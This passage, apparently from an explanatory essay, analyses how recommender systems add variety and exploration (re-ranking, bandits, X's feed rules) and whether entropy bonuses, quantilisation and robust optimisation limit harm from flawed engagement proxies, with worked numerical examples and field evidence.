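| Multiplicative surprise, $c = 4$ | Whale documentary | Detective series | Heist film |

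The multiplicative reward gives the viewer something new but also two crime programmes, because it compares each item with her history and not with the rest of the list. Maximal marginal relevance compares items within the list instead, so it could produce a mix of topics she already knows. Like the additive reward, it can also promote an item nobody wants. If the service had a fourth slot and kept $\lambda$ at 0.5, the tax lecture would score 0 and fill that slot ahead of the heist film.

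A determinantal point process scores a whole set at once. It starts from a table $L$ with an entry for each pair of items, $L_{ij} = q_i q_j s_{ij}$, where $q$ is an item's quality and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of the pair. The score of a set is the determinant of the part of the table that covers its items. For two items this comes to

$$q_1^2 \, q_2^2 \, (1 - s_{12}^2),$$

which is large when both items are good and shrinks to zero as they become identical. Let quality be predicted engagement, and suppose the two crime programmes have a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs 0. The detective series and the sitcom score 0.0036, while the detective series and the heist film score only 0.0013. Any set that includes the tax lecture scores zero. That protection depends on how the operator turns predictions into quality, since some versions give every item a quality above zero. Checking every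 possible set would take too long in a large catalogue, so services usually add items one at a time here too.

Some methods produce variety without a diversity term. *Improving Recommendation System Serendipity Through Lexicase Selection* (Boldi, Annatone and colleagues, 2023) takes one such method from evolutionary computing. A typical film recommender predicts how much a user will like a film by adding up how well it matches their tastes on many dimensions. Lexicase selection instead puts the dimensions in random order, keeps only the films that come close to the best match on the first, then narrows those down by the second, and so on until one film is left. It repeats this with a new random order for each place in the list. A film that matches one of the user's tastes very well can therefore be recommended even if its total is mediocre.

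None of these re-ranking methods changes the ranker's predictions or objective. But they can indirectly affect what it learns if the service later retrains it on clicks from the re-ranked lists.

### Showing items in order to learn

Bandit methods treat each recommendation partly as an experiment. Their name comes from the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, where a player has to decide how long to keep testing a machine that looks poor. One common approach, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each item's estimated reward:

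$$\text{score}(i) = \hat{r}_i + \kappa \times \text{sd}_i.$$

Here $\text{sd}_i$ is the standard deviation of the estimate $\hat{r}_i$, and $\kappa$ is the weight of the bonus. Suppose the estimate of 0.12 for the whale documentary has a standard deviation of 0.12, while the estimates for the two crime programmes have standard deviations of 0.02. With $\kappa = 2$, the documentary scores 0.36 and the detective series 0.34, so the service shows the documentary first. The bonus shrinks as evidence comes in. The documentary then drops out of the list if the viewer ignores it, but a higher estimate may keep it there if she likes it. An additive surprise reward does not shrink in this way, because a topic she ignores remains surprising.

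Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a fixed bonus. For each item, the system draws a random value from the range that the evidence supports, and it then shows the item with the highest draw. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, used this method at the Chinese company Baidu to choose between headlines for the same article. They drew each headline's click rate $\theta$ from a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion:

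$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1 + \text{clicks},\; 1 + \text{views} - \text{clicks}).$$

Suppose one headline has had 300 clicks from 1,000 views and a new one has had 2 clicks from 10. The first headline's draws will nearly all be close to 0.30. The second headline's draws will vary widely and beat the first's about 31 per cent of the time, so it will continue to get views until the system has more data on it. Baidu's version also stops testing a headline once there is enough confidence that the headline is better or worse than the original, or once it has had a fixed number of views.

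Clicks on individual headlines are easy to count, but a large video service has too little data on most combinations of user and video. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, therefore built Thompson sampling into a neural network that ranks short videos for billions of users at Google. The network summarises each combination of user and video as a list of numbers $\phi$ and predicts whether the user will finish the video. Instead of using the prediction itself, the system draws a score from

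$$\mathcal{N}\big(\phi^\top \beta,\; \sigma^2 \phi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi\big), \qquad \Sigma = \epsilon I + \sum_{\tau} \phi_\tau \phi_\tau^\top,$$

and converts it into a probability. The mean $\phi^\top \beta$ is the network's usual prediction before that conversion. The matrix $\Sigma$ accumulates the combinations the network has already seen, so the variance is small for familiar ones and large for unfamiliar ones. The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the calculation stable, and $\sigma^2$ sets the overall amount of randomness. Su and colleagues set $\sigma^2$ to 10, which made the uncertainty roughly match the disagreement between five separately trained models.

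Uncertainty was higher for new and unpopular videos, but it hardly depended on how active the user was. The method is therefore better suited to learning about unfamiliar videos than about unfamiliar users. It also doesn't change the system's aim, which is still to find videos that people will finish.

Reserving slots is a simpler way to collect data. In another experiment, Su and colleagues reserved slots for videos that were new or had received few positive responses. A separate retrieval system nominated these videos, and the usual ranker ordered them. Once a video had received enough positive responses, it was no longer eligible for these slots and had to compete with all other videos. The retrieval system chose videos similar to those the user had already watched, so a crime fan would mostly have seen new crime videos. Su and colleagues call this item exploration, which gives new videos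 a chance to be seen, and distinguish it from user exploration, which looks for new interests.

### The rules in X's feed

The code for X's "For You" feed shows how a large service combines several of these methods. X added the working values of its ranking weights on 13 August 2026, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The published code is still incomplete because X held back the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

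The clearest diversity rule limits repeated authors. In *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the newer code that its author made with the help of AI, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent and the fourth 34 per cent, with a minimum of 25 per cent. These figures fit the formula

$$m_k = 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5^k,$$

where $k$ is the number of posts by the same author that come earlier in the ranking. If one author has four posts that each score 0.80, the rule reduces them to 0.80, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.275. Another author's post with a score of 0.40 would then move ahead of the last two. The rule says nothing about topics, so eight accounts posting about the same quarrel would each keep their full score. The first three percentages also appear in *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an analysis of code the company published earlier,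 which suggests that the rule has been in place for some time.

A later step compares the posts themselves. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X applies a determinantal point process to roughly the top 150 posts, with a weight of 0.65 on a scale where 1 would count only the original scores and lower values favour diversity more. X then sorts the selected posts by their original scores. Similarity can therefore remove a post from the selection, but it does not affect the order of the posts that remain.

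X also gives new posts something like a reserved slot. A post is eligible if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and it has had fewer than 1,000 views. The system can raise one eligible post's score to near that of the post in fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed of 35. The code also contains a bandit that would choose this post by sampling possible like rates, but it is off by default.

Another rule works against discovery. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, so these posts need an initial score a third higher to match an original post from an account the user follows. Unlike the boost for new posts, this rule applies regardless of how well known the account is.

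### Language models as a source of variety

Re-ranking cannot restore variety that the earlier stages never produced, as Chen, Cheng and colleagues point out. At Baidu they therefore trained a language model to write several different headlines for each article in one go. The reward adds a diversity bonus to the headlines' average quality, which includes their predicted click rate, how far they depart from the original headline, and whether they are faithful to the article. The bonus grows as redundancy falls, and they define redundancy as

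$$\text{Red} = \frac{\text{number of characters that all the headlines share}}{\text{number of different characters in all the headlines together}}.$$

This measure is crude, because if four headlines are identical and a fifth shares no characters with them, redundancy is zero and the model gets the full bonus. The bonus shapes the language model's objective, and the bandit then learns which of its headlines people click on. But both affect only how an article is presented after the recommender has chosen it, so they do not introduce readers to unfamiliar subjects.

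In other systems the language model picks the items. *SAGE* (Xie, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained one to generate lists of six recommendations for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app. The aim was to break up "information cocoons", feeds that keep returning to what users already like. When users respond well to a new item, the method allows a larger update to the model than usual. When users reject a list, the correction is supposed to be stronger if the list was less varied than average, so that the model learns to avoid safe repetition but still tries new things.

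The formula in the paper does not achieve the second of these effects. It divides the correction for a rejected list by

$$\Phi = \max\left(1, \frac{1 - r}{\lambda}\right).$$

The ratio $r$ compares the list's probability under the updated model with its probability under the old one, and $\lambda$ rises above 1 when the list lacks variety. Since $r$ is always positive and $\lambda$ is never below 1, the fraction is less than 1, so $\Phi$ equals 1 for every rejected list, varied or not. The formula may be a misprint, and the code may do what Xie and colleagues describe.

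Ishida, Makino and Sugiura (2026), in *QD-Rec*, combine a language model with a bandit for decisions such as which company to buy or which paper to read. The bandit first selects an item from a fixed collection by

$$\text{score}(i) = \text{sampled quality}(i) + \beta \times \text{distance to the nearest item already kept}.$$

The language model then writes a reason why the item would suit the person making the decision, sometimes adapting reasons it wrote earlier for other items. A second model checks whether the new recommendation differs enough from similar ones in the collection of results. If it doesn't, the system keeps it only if it beats its nearest neighbour in a direct comparison by a judge who does not know which is new.

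The distance bonus resembles an additive surprise reward, but Ishida and colleagues add it only when choosing what to try. The bandit learns from the quality score without the bonus, so an unusual item that scores badly lowers the system's estimate of similar items. How well this corrects mistakes depends on where the score comes from. In tests with children's books, it came from real readers' ratings. In the main tests on company acquisitions, customers and research papers, another language model supplied it, so the bandit was learning what that model would rate highly.

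## In theory, does spreading recommendations limit the damage from a flawed proxy?

The entropy bonus is the easiest of these methods to analyse, because the scores alone determine how often the service will show each item. Suppose the service makes one recommendation from $n$ items. Item $i$ has a proxy score $r_i$, and the service shows it with probability $p_i$. If the bonus has weight $\alpha$, the service chooses the probabilities that maximise

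$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \alpha \sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The first sum is the average score. The second, with its minus sign, is $\alpha$ times the entropy. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one item to another cannot raise the total, so the total must increase at the same rate with each $p_i$:

$$r_i - \alpha(\log p_i + 1) = \text{the same constant for every item}.$$

Solving for $p_i$, and making the probabilities add up to 1, gives

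$$p_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\alpha)}.$$

### One piece of clickbait among ten items

Suppose nine items have a proxy score of 1 and are worth 1 to the user. The tenth is clickbait, with a proxy score of 3 and a value of −1. The formula gives the clickbait a share of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 9\exp(-2/\alpha)},$$

and the average value to the user is 1 minus twice that share. The last column of the table shows what happens if the tenth item is not clickbait after all and is truly worth 3.

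| Weight $\alpha$ | Share of the tenth item | Average value if it is clickbait | Average value if it is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | −0.72 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 1.46 |
| Even spread | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The bonus limits the damage even if the operator does not know which item is overrated. But it cannot do better than picking items at random, which here gives 0.80 on average, while removing the clickbait would give 1. If nine of the ten items were clickbait, picking at random would give −0.80.

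The bonus also limits recommendations of the tenth item just as much when its high score is deserved. At a weight of 1, the bonus raises the average value by 1.10 if the item is clickbait and lowers it by 1.10 if the item is worth 3.

On average, a moderate weight is hard to justify in this example. If there is a probability $h$ that the tenth item is clickbait, the expected value is

$$1 + \text{share} \times (2 - 4h).$$

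When $h$ is below one half, the service should show the item every time. When $h$ is above one half, it should show the item as little as possible. No intermediate share beats both extremes. This ignores what the service learns by showing the item, which matters in models where a recommender learns whether people prefer popular or niche items.

The right weight also depends on the size of the catalogue. With 10 million ordinary items instead of nine, the clickbait's share is 98 per cent at a weight of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent at a weight of 0.2. An operator who cannot measure user value would have trouble finding the right setting in such a narrow range.

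### Entropy as planning for the worst case

The main theoretical argument for the bonus concerns worst cases. Let $q$ be any set of probabilities over the same items. Then

$$H(p) = \min_q \sum_i p_i(-\log q_i),$$

because the sum on the right equals $H(p)$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from $q$, which is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$. The service's objective is therefore the same as

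$$\min_q \sum_i p_i (r_i - \alpha \log q_i).$$

The service behaves as if an adversary, after seeing its probabilities, could replace each score $r_i$ with $r_i - \alpha \log q_i$, choosing the $q$ that gives the service the lowest expected score. The service spreads its recommendations because putting them all on one item would make it easy for the adversary to target that item.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) showed that this equivalence also holds for other penalties that keep a system's choices spread out. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proved it for reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus and described the rewards the adversary can choose from.

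They also tested the result on four simulated control tasks. Systems trained with and without the bonus both earned high ordinary rewards, but only those trained with it did well under the worst-case reward. That reward equals the original reward minus the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action, and training with the bonus aims to maximise its average. The test therefore confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about whether real proxies go wrong in this way.

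Eysenbach and Levine also trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a target, then put an obstacle in the way. The robot trained with the bonus often got round the obstacle because it had learned several routes, while the one trained without it nearly always hit the obstacle. In this experiment the environment changed but the goal was still correct, whereas a recommender with a flawed proxy has the wrong goal even if its environment stays the same.

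Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, pointed out that in the entropy version of the argument the adversary can only raise scores, because $-\log q_i$ is never negative, whereas the usual worry about a proxy is that it is too high. They instead measure the spread by its divergence from a reference distribution. If the reference is an even spread, this only subtracts the constant $\alpha \log n$ from the objective, so the best probabilities stay the same, but the guarantee now covers rewards that are lower than the proxy for some items.

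Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward of item $i$. The guarantee covers every set of errors for which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \exp(\Delta_i/\alpha) \le 1.$$

For errors in this set, the average true reward is at least as high as the value of the penalised objective. The condition is strict about overstatement because an item with $\Delta_i = 0$ already contributes exactly its share of the limit, so any overrated item must be offset by underrated ones. The proxy cannot overstate rewards on average across the catalogue, and it cannot overstate any single item's reward by more than $\alpha \log n$.

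The clickbait example fails this test at every weight, because the proxy overstates one item by 4 and gets the other nine right. At a weight of 1, the proxy could overstate an item by at most 2.3 and still pass. At a weight of 2 the limit is 4.6, but an overstatement of 4 would pass only if each of the nine ordinary items were worth about 3.5 instead of 1.

The worst case the service does prepare for is much milder. At a weight of 1, the adversary does the most damage by cutting the clickbait's score from 3 to 1.49 and raising the other nine from 1 to 1.49, so that all ten are equally good. A heavier weight covers more errors but lowers the guaranteed average reward, from 1.49 at a weight of 1 to 1.32 at a weight of 2.

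A weaker guarantee covers the clickbait example. Adding the same constant to every item's value does not change which items are best, and at a weight of 2, adding 0.99 brings the example into the set. Subtracting the constant afterwards leaves a guaranteed average value of 0.33, compared with an actual value of 0.54. But the operator has to know how badly the proxy overrates the clickbait to find the constant, and could use that knowledge to correct the score instead.

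### When the objective leaves something out

A proxy can also go wrong by measuring some things correctly and leaving others out, a loss that Wang and colleagues call "objective compression". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this fault with content recommendation as their example. Their imaginary designer cares about four attributes of a feed: advertising revenue ($A$), the quality of engagement ($B$), the diversity of content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$). Total utility is their sum. Because users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, the feed cannot have as much as it likes of all four:

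$$A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100.$$

The designer starts with a chronological or random feed, in which diversity and well-being are high, and sets the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility ended below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

For example, suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. If the system raises the first two together at the expense of the others, the total rises to 20 when all four reach 5. The proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero. Revenue and engagement quality are then 7.07 each, and the total is 14.1.

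If the designer adds diversity to the proxy, the system drives only well-being to zero. The other three end at 5.77 each, for a total of 17.3, better than both 14.1 and the original 16. So adding diversity can help even when the proxy is still incomplete.

How much spreading recommendations helps depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall. Suppose each can fall to −10, and every point below zero frees one unit of the budget of 100. For example, quarrels might damage a community but keep people using the app.

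| Attributes in the proxy | Final utility if omitted attributes stop at 0 | Final utility if they can fall to −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, engagement quality | 14.1 | −4.5 |
| Revenue, engagement quality, diversity | 17.3 | 8.2 |
| All four | 20.0 | 20.0 |

In the last column, adding diversity still reduces the damage, but the feed ends up well below its starting utility of 16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result. In their model, more of any attribute is better for people but uses more of a limited resource, and the system optimises its proxy as far as it can. Optimising *any* incomplete proxy then eventually takes utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, going far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

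The first condition holds, for instance, if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each always uses at least some minimum amount of resource per unit, and the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. Extra revenue then adds less and less utility, but the system keeps giving up whatever its proxy leaves out to get it.

A designer who adds diversity but omits well-being therefore gets no protection against a collapse in well-being. The model also makes the designer's task easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the system measures diversity directly. A real service would use a score such as intra-list distance, which can be high for a list containing duplicates. However, the theorem describes optimisation taken to its limit. In the example, a designer who stopped the system at the right moment would have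 got the full 20 with only two attributes in the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell base one of their proposed remedies on this. The designer builds the proxy from the attributes that currently offer the most utility per unit of resource, lets the system run for a short time, and then chooses again. At the start of the example, these attributes are revenue and engagement quality, since the feed already has plenty of diversity. The designer adds diversity to the proxy only once it has become scarce. The method works if the system doesn't waste resources and changes slowly enough for the designer to respond, but the designer must also be able to tell which attributes have become scarce.

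A second remedy is to stop the system from changing anything its proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this is hard when the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown.

### Very large errors, and errors that feed on themselves

An entropy bonus of any fixed weight fails if the proxy's errors are large enough. If the clickbait among the ten items scored 30 instead of 3, it would still get more than 99.999 per cent of recommendations with a bonus weight of 2.

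How often such errors occur depends on the tail of their distribution. Height has a light tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average, while wealth has a heavy tail, so a few people are thousands of times richer than the average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied how tails affect a penalty commonly used in training language models. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained system's choices from those of a trusted earlier version. An entropy bonus is the special case of this penalty in which the trusted version chooses evenly among all items.

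They proved that if the scores of the trusted version's choices have a heavy tail, some other system can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the trusted version. It does this by very rarely choosing an item with an enormous score.

Suppose the trusted system chooses an item scoring above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. It then picks an item scoring above a million once in a trillion choices, and such items score two million on average. Raising that rate to once in 100,000 adds about 20 to the average score but only about 0.00015 to the divergence. If the tail were light, with a probability of $e^{-t}$, raising the rate to once in 100,000 would add about 10 to the divergence.

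If errors in the proxy cause the heavy tail, the new system can score far higher while users are no better off. This failure would also be hard to spot, because the new system behaves like the trusted one nearly all the time. Wahi makes the related, more general point that a small change from a baseline can favour an exploit that was already nearby, while a large change may go in directions where the proxy is accurate.

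The theorem shows that such systems exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will usually find them. They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit, gradually relaxing the penalty raises average value without limit. They add that independence probably fails in practice. When they used one reward model to score 16,000 texts generated by a language model, the scores were close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail. This is some reassurance about that reward model, but it is not evidence about recommenders.

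Capping the proxy prevents the extreme case. The score in X's feed is already bounded because it is a weighted sum of probabilities. Minutes watched and money spent have no natural limit, so a service that optimises them may need to set one.

Recommenders can also create large errors by changing the people they serve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a user whose stated preference drifts towards whatever the service has shown. Each item is a number $x$, and the user's original taste is also a number, $\theta$. After $t$ items, the stated preference is

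$$\theta_t = \frac{w\theta + x_1 + \dots + x_t}{w + t}.$$

The weight $w$ is the number of items the original taste counts for. After each item, the user tells the service whether the next should be higher or lower, and the service adjusts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang randomly drew 100,000 versions of the service, which differed in how far they moved after each answer, and gave each two scores over 100 rounds. They calculated the test score as if the original taste counted for 50 items. The true score used the correct figure, 5, so the test underestimated how easily the user would drift.

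The two scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of 986. The highest true score of any version was 56,539.

Part of this gap comes from how El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated satisfaction. The formula gives 100,000 points for an item that matches the user's current preference exactly and about 100 for one that misses by 0.1, so small differences between versions change the score enormously. The true score also compares items with the user's drifted preference, not their original taste. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example is not compelling evidence that the same happens in practice.

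Adding variety would not necessarily stop the drift, because the stated preference depends only on the average of what the user has seen. If a user's original taste is 0.2 and counts for 5 items, then after 100 items that average 1, the stated preference is 0.96, whether all of them were at 1 or half were at 0 and half at 2. A varied feed protects this user only if its average stays close to the original taste.

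### Staying close to a trusted feed

Quantilisation is another way to limit optimisation. The service starts with a distribution of items that it trusts, such as the posts in a chronological feed or the choices of human editors. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction $f$. Nothing can become more than $1/f$ times as common as in the trusted distribution. If one post in a thousand in that distribution is harmful, picking from the top tenth will show a harmful post at most one time in a hundred.

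This limit holds however wrong the proxy is. Suppose the trusted distribution is an even spread over the ten items. Picking at random from the top half then shows the clickbait 20 per cent of the time, whether its proxy score is 3 or 30. The drawback is that an item truly worth 30 would also appear only 20 per cent of the time.

Choosing the fraction is difficult. Kwa and colleagues analysed a similar procedure, which accepts any item with a score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average value of accepted items grows without limit if the errors have a sufficiently light tail and value has no upper limit. If the errors have a much heavier tail than value, the average eventually returns to what it would have been without selection. Both results again assume that errors are independent of value.

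El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimated how selective one can afford to be. When errors have a heavy tail, their rule of thumb is that picking from a top fraction smaller than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1}$$

can do more harm than good, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and value. With a correlation of 0.9 this is about half of all items, and with 0.99 it is 14 per cent. A feed that shows 10 of 1,000 candidates picks the top 1 per cent, which would require a correlation of 0.99995. Normally distributed errors are far more forgiving. With a correlation of 0.99, a rough formula from the same paper would allow a service to pick one item in about 50 billion.

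Robust optimisation builds the worst case into the objective directly. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that, across the choices a trusted system makes, the true reward has a known positive correlation $r$ with the proxy. They then look for the system that does best under the worst reward consistent with this. Let $z$ be the proxy, rescaled so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 under the trusted system. The objective comes to

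$$r \, \mathbb{E}_p[z] - \sqrt{1 - r^2} \, \sqrt{\chi^2(p \,\|\, p_0) - \mathbb{E}_p[z]^2},$$

where $p_0$ is the trusted distribution and $\chi^2(p \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_i p_i^2/p_{0,i} - 1$ is another measure of distance from it.

The original ten items violate the assumption. When recommendations are spread evenly across them, proxy and value have a correlation of −1, because proxy scores differ only between the clickbait and the other items, and the clickbait has the higher score but the lower value. A method that relies on a positive correlation cannot help with these items.

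A slightly richer catalogue shows how the methods compare when the proxy is useful overall. Suppose four items have a score and value of 0, five have a score and value of 2, and one piece of clickbait has a score of 3 and a value of −1. The correlation between score and value is now 0.42. If the trusted distribution is an even spread, the robust solution shows each item in proportion to its score. The four worthless items never appear, each good item appears 15 per cent of the time, and the clickbait appears 23 per cent.

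| Method | Share of the top item | Average value if it is clickbait | Average value if it is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score only | 1.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 |
| Entropy bonus, weight 2 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 1.84 |
| Quantilisation, top 30 per cent | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Quantilisation, top 60 per cent | 0.17 | 1.50 | 2.17 |
| Robust optimisation | 0.23 | 1.31 | 2.23 |

The entropy bonus does worse than robust optimisation in both cases, because it gives 18 per cent of recommendations to worthless items that the proxy had correctly scored low. If the top item is clickbait, no weight on the bonus raises its result above 1.03. Quantilisation does best when the fraction matches the number of items worth showing, but an operator would not know that number in advance. These results depend on the catalogue, and the entropy bonus would lose less if the low-scoring items were better than they seemed.

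The robust solution raises or lowers each item's probability in proportion to how far its score is from the average. The resulting change in average value depends only on the correlation and on how much value varies between items, so an adversary who must keep both fixed cannot reduce it. The solution is the same for any assumed correlation up to about 0.96, so the operator needs only a rough estimate, as long as the correlation really is positive.

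Liu and colleagues tested their method in five environments modelled on real-world problems. It had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises distance from the trusted system. But the worst case here covers only rewards that satisfy the correlation assumption, so the tests do not show what happens when the assumption fails.

Quantilisation picks only items that the trusted feed has already shown. Robust optimisation also leaves out unseen items, because the correlation places no limit on how bad they might be. A service that strictly followed either method would never show the subscriber who loves the sea her first documentary about it unless the trusted feed already included some.

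## Does exploration correct the proxy or help the system exploit it?

Exploration could reveal that the subscriber loves documentaries about the sea or, equally, that she can't resist celebrity quarrels. A theoretical model and a field experiment illustrate how differently such discoveries can affect users.

### When a few people love something unusual

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a service that repeatedly offers a user two items. Each time, she picks one or does something else. Popular items appeal about equally to everyone, while niche items delight a few people and put off the rest. The service does not know at first which type of user it has, but it can learn from her choices.

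The utility she gets from item $i$ is

$$u_i = V_{\text{type}(i)} + \epsilon_i,$$

where $V$ is her base utility for that type of item and $\epsilon_i$ is a random amount that varies between items and averages zero. Doing something else has a base utility of 0. Popular items have a positive base utility, $V_P$. Niche items have a base utility of $(1-p)/p$ for a share $p$ of users and −1 for everyone else, which averages out at zero. If one user in 100 loves the niche, for example, it is worth 99 to her and −1 to each of the others.

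The user always picks whichever of the three options has the highest utility. With a standard assumption about the random amounts (that they follow a Gumbel distribution), two items with base utilities $V_1$ and $V_2$ give

$$P(\text{she picks an item}) = \frac{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}{1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}, \qquad \text{expected utility} = \ln\left(1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}\right).$$

In this model, engagement is the number of times a user picks an item, so a pick that delights her counts the same as one she finds only slightly better than nothing.

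Besbes and colleagues compared two policies for choosing the items. The always-popular policy offers two popular items every time, and they proved that it maximises engagement when the share of niche lovers is small enough. The other policy, PEAR, starts with one popular and one niche item, and after each choice it updates the probability that the user loves the niche. It keeps offering one of each while that probability is at least its starting value, $p$, and otherwise offers only popular items. When $p$ is tiny, a niche lover would almost never pass up a niche item, so a user who passes one up in the first round gets only popular items from then on.

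Suppose $V_P$ is 1 and the share $p$ of niche lovers shrinks towards zero. Under the always-popular policy, the chance that a user picks an item is $2e/(1+2e) = 0.845$, and her expected utility is $\ln(1+2e) = 1.86$. In PEAR's first round, nearly all users dislike the niche item, so their chance of engagement falls to 0.755 and their expected utility to 1.41. The few niche lovers each get a utility of about $(1-p)/p$, so together they add about 1 to the average across all users, raising it to 2.41. Engagement is 10.6 per cent lower than under the always-popular policy, and utility is 29.3 per cent higher.

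Over many rounds, the comparison depends on the discount factor, the weight of each round relative to the one before. A discount factor of 0 means that only the first round counts, while 0.999 gives the future as much total weight as 1,000 equal rounds. Besbes and colleagues report these changes from the always-popular policy to PEAR:

| Discount factor | Engagement | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
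| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

Engagement falls so little because PEAR stops exploring quickly. A user who dislikes the niche still picks a niche item 9 per cent of the time because of the random amounts, so she sees mixed offers for 1.1 rounds on average. The service loses about a tenth of one engagement per user, however long she stays, while the niche lovers keep gaining in every round.

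Nearly everyone is slightly worse off under PEAR. If one user in 1,000 loves the niche, the other 999 each lose about 0.5 units of utility once, while that user gains about 997 units in every round. Average utility rises by more than half because Besbes and colleagues assume that the strength of a taste is exactly proportional to its rarity. It would not rise this much if that user only quite liked the niche.

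Engagement and utility also don't always conflict. Niche lovers engage more often when they can get niche items, so with enough of these users, exploration can gain more engagement than it loses. With a discount factor of 0.999, the break-even point under the model's formulas is about one niche lover in 1,600 users. If niche lovers are more common than that, a patient operator that cares only about engagement would do better with PEAR than with the always-popular policy.

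To use PEAR, an operator must know how common and how strong the niche taste is. Besbes and colleagues therefore also simulated a simpler policy that doesn't require this information. It offers one item of each type for a fixed number of rounds, then only the type the user chose more often. They also varied the distribution of tastes. When few users liked the niche and the operator was patient, this policy also lost very little engagement and raised utility substantially.

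### The same clicks with the opposite value

The gain depends mainly on the assumption that users choose what is best for them. When a user in this model picks a niche item, it is worth more to her than the popular one and more than anything else she could be doing. Engagement doesn't measure *how much* she values the item, but she never engages with something that harms her, so PEAR can improve utility without measuring it.

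Suppose instead that niche items harm the rare users who can't resist them as much as Besbes and colleagues assume these users benefit. The users make the same choices, so PEAR keeps offering them niche items, and every engagement figure in the table stays the same. But these users now subtract 1 from average utility in each round instead of adding 1. With a discount factor of 0.999, PEAR lowers utility by 53.7 per cent. An operator who could see only users' choices could not tell the two cases apart.

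Besbes and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences to future work, along with changing tastes and the possibility that users tire of a type of item. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) studies inconsistent preferences and identifies a way exploration can harm users. Adding an item to a user's options is a good way to learn what she prefers, but if the item is tempting and not very enriching, it can draw her away from something better that was already on offer. This cannot happen in Besbes and colleagues' model of popular and niche items, because there the user ignores any item that is not the best one for her.

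### The sleep reminders

One of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, ran a campaign whose stated aim was to get people to bed, but it had an effect like that of exploration. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses it as a field experiment. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 per cent of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

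Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 users from the boosted group and 100,000 from the rest, all of whom had used the app on the first day. With the boost, 18.5 per cent of the first group got a reminder in their feeds, compared with 2.3 per cent of the second. During the campaign, the boosted group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 per cent more time overall.

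These averages include the many people in the boosted group who never received a reminder. If the boost affected only people who received a reminder because of it, it raised their late-night use by 93 per cent and their total use by 13.5 per cent. These are very large effects for a single short video, given that a typical user gets about 400 recommendations a day.

Late-night use remained higher after the boost ended. By a slightly different weekly calculation, it was 13.8 per cent above the comparison group's in the campaign week, 6.9 per cent above the week after, and 3.6 per cent above in the eighth week. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0 per cent higher for six weeks, after which Luo and colleagues could no longer detect a difference. The evidence for a lasting rise is much weaker for total use than for late-night use, because the weekly differences in total use are at most about twice their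 standard errors, while those in late-night use are roughly four to seven times theirs.

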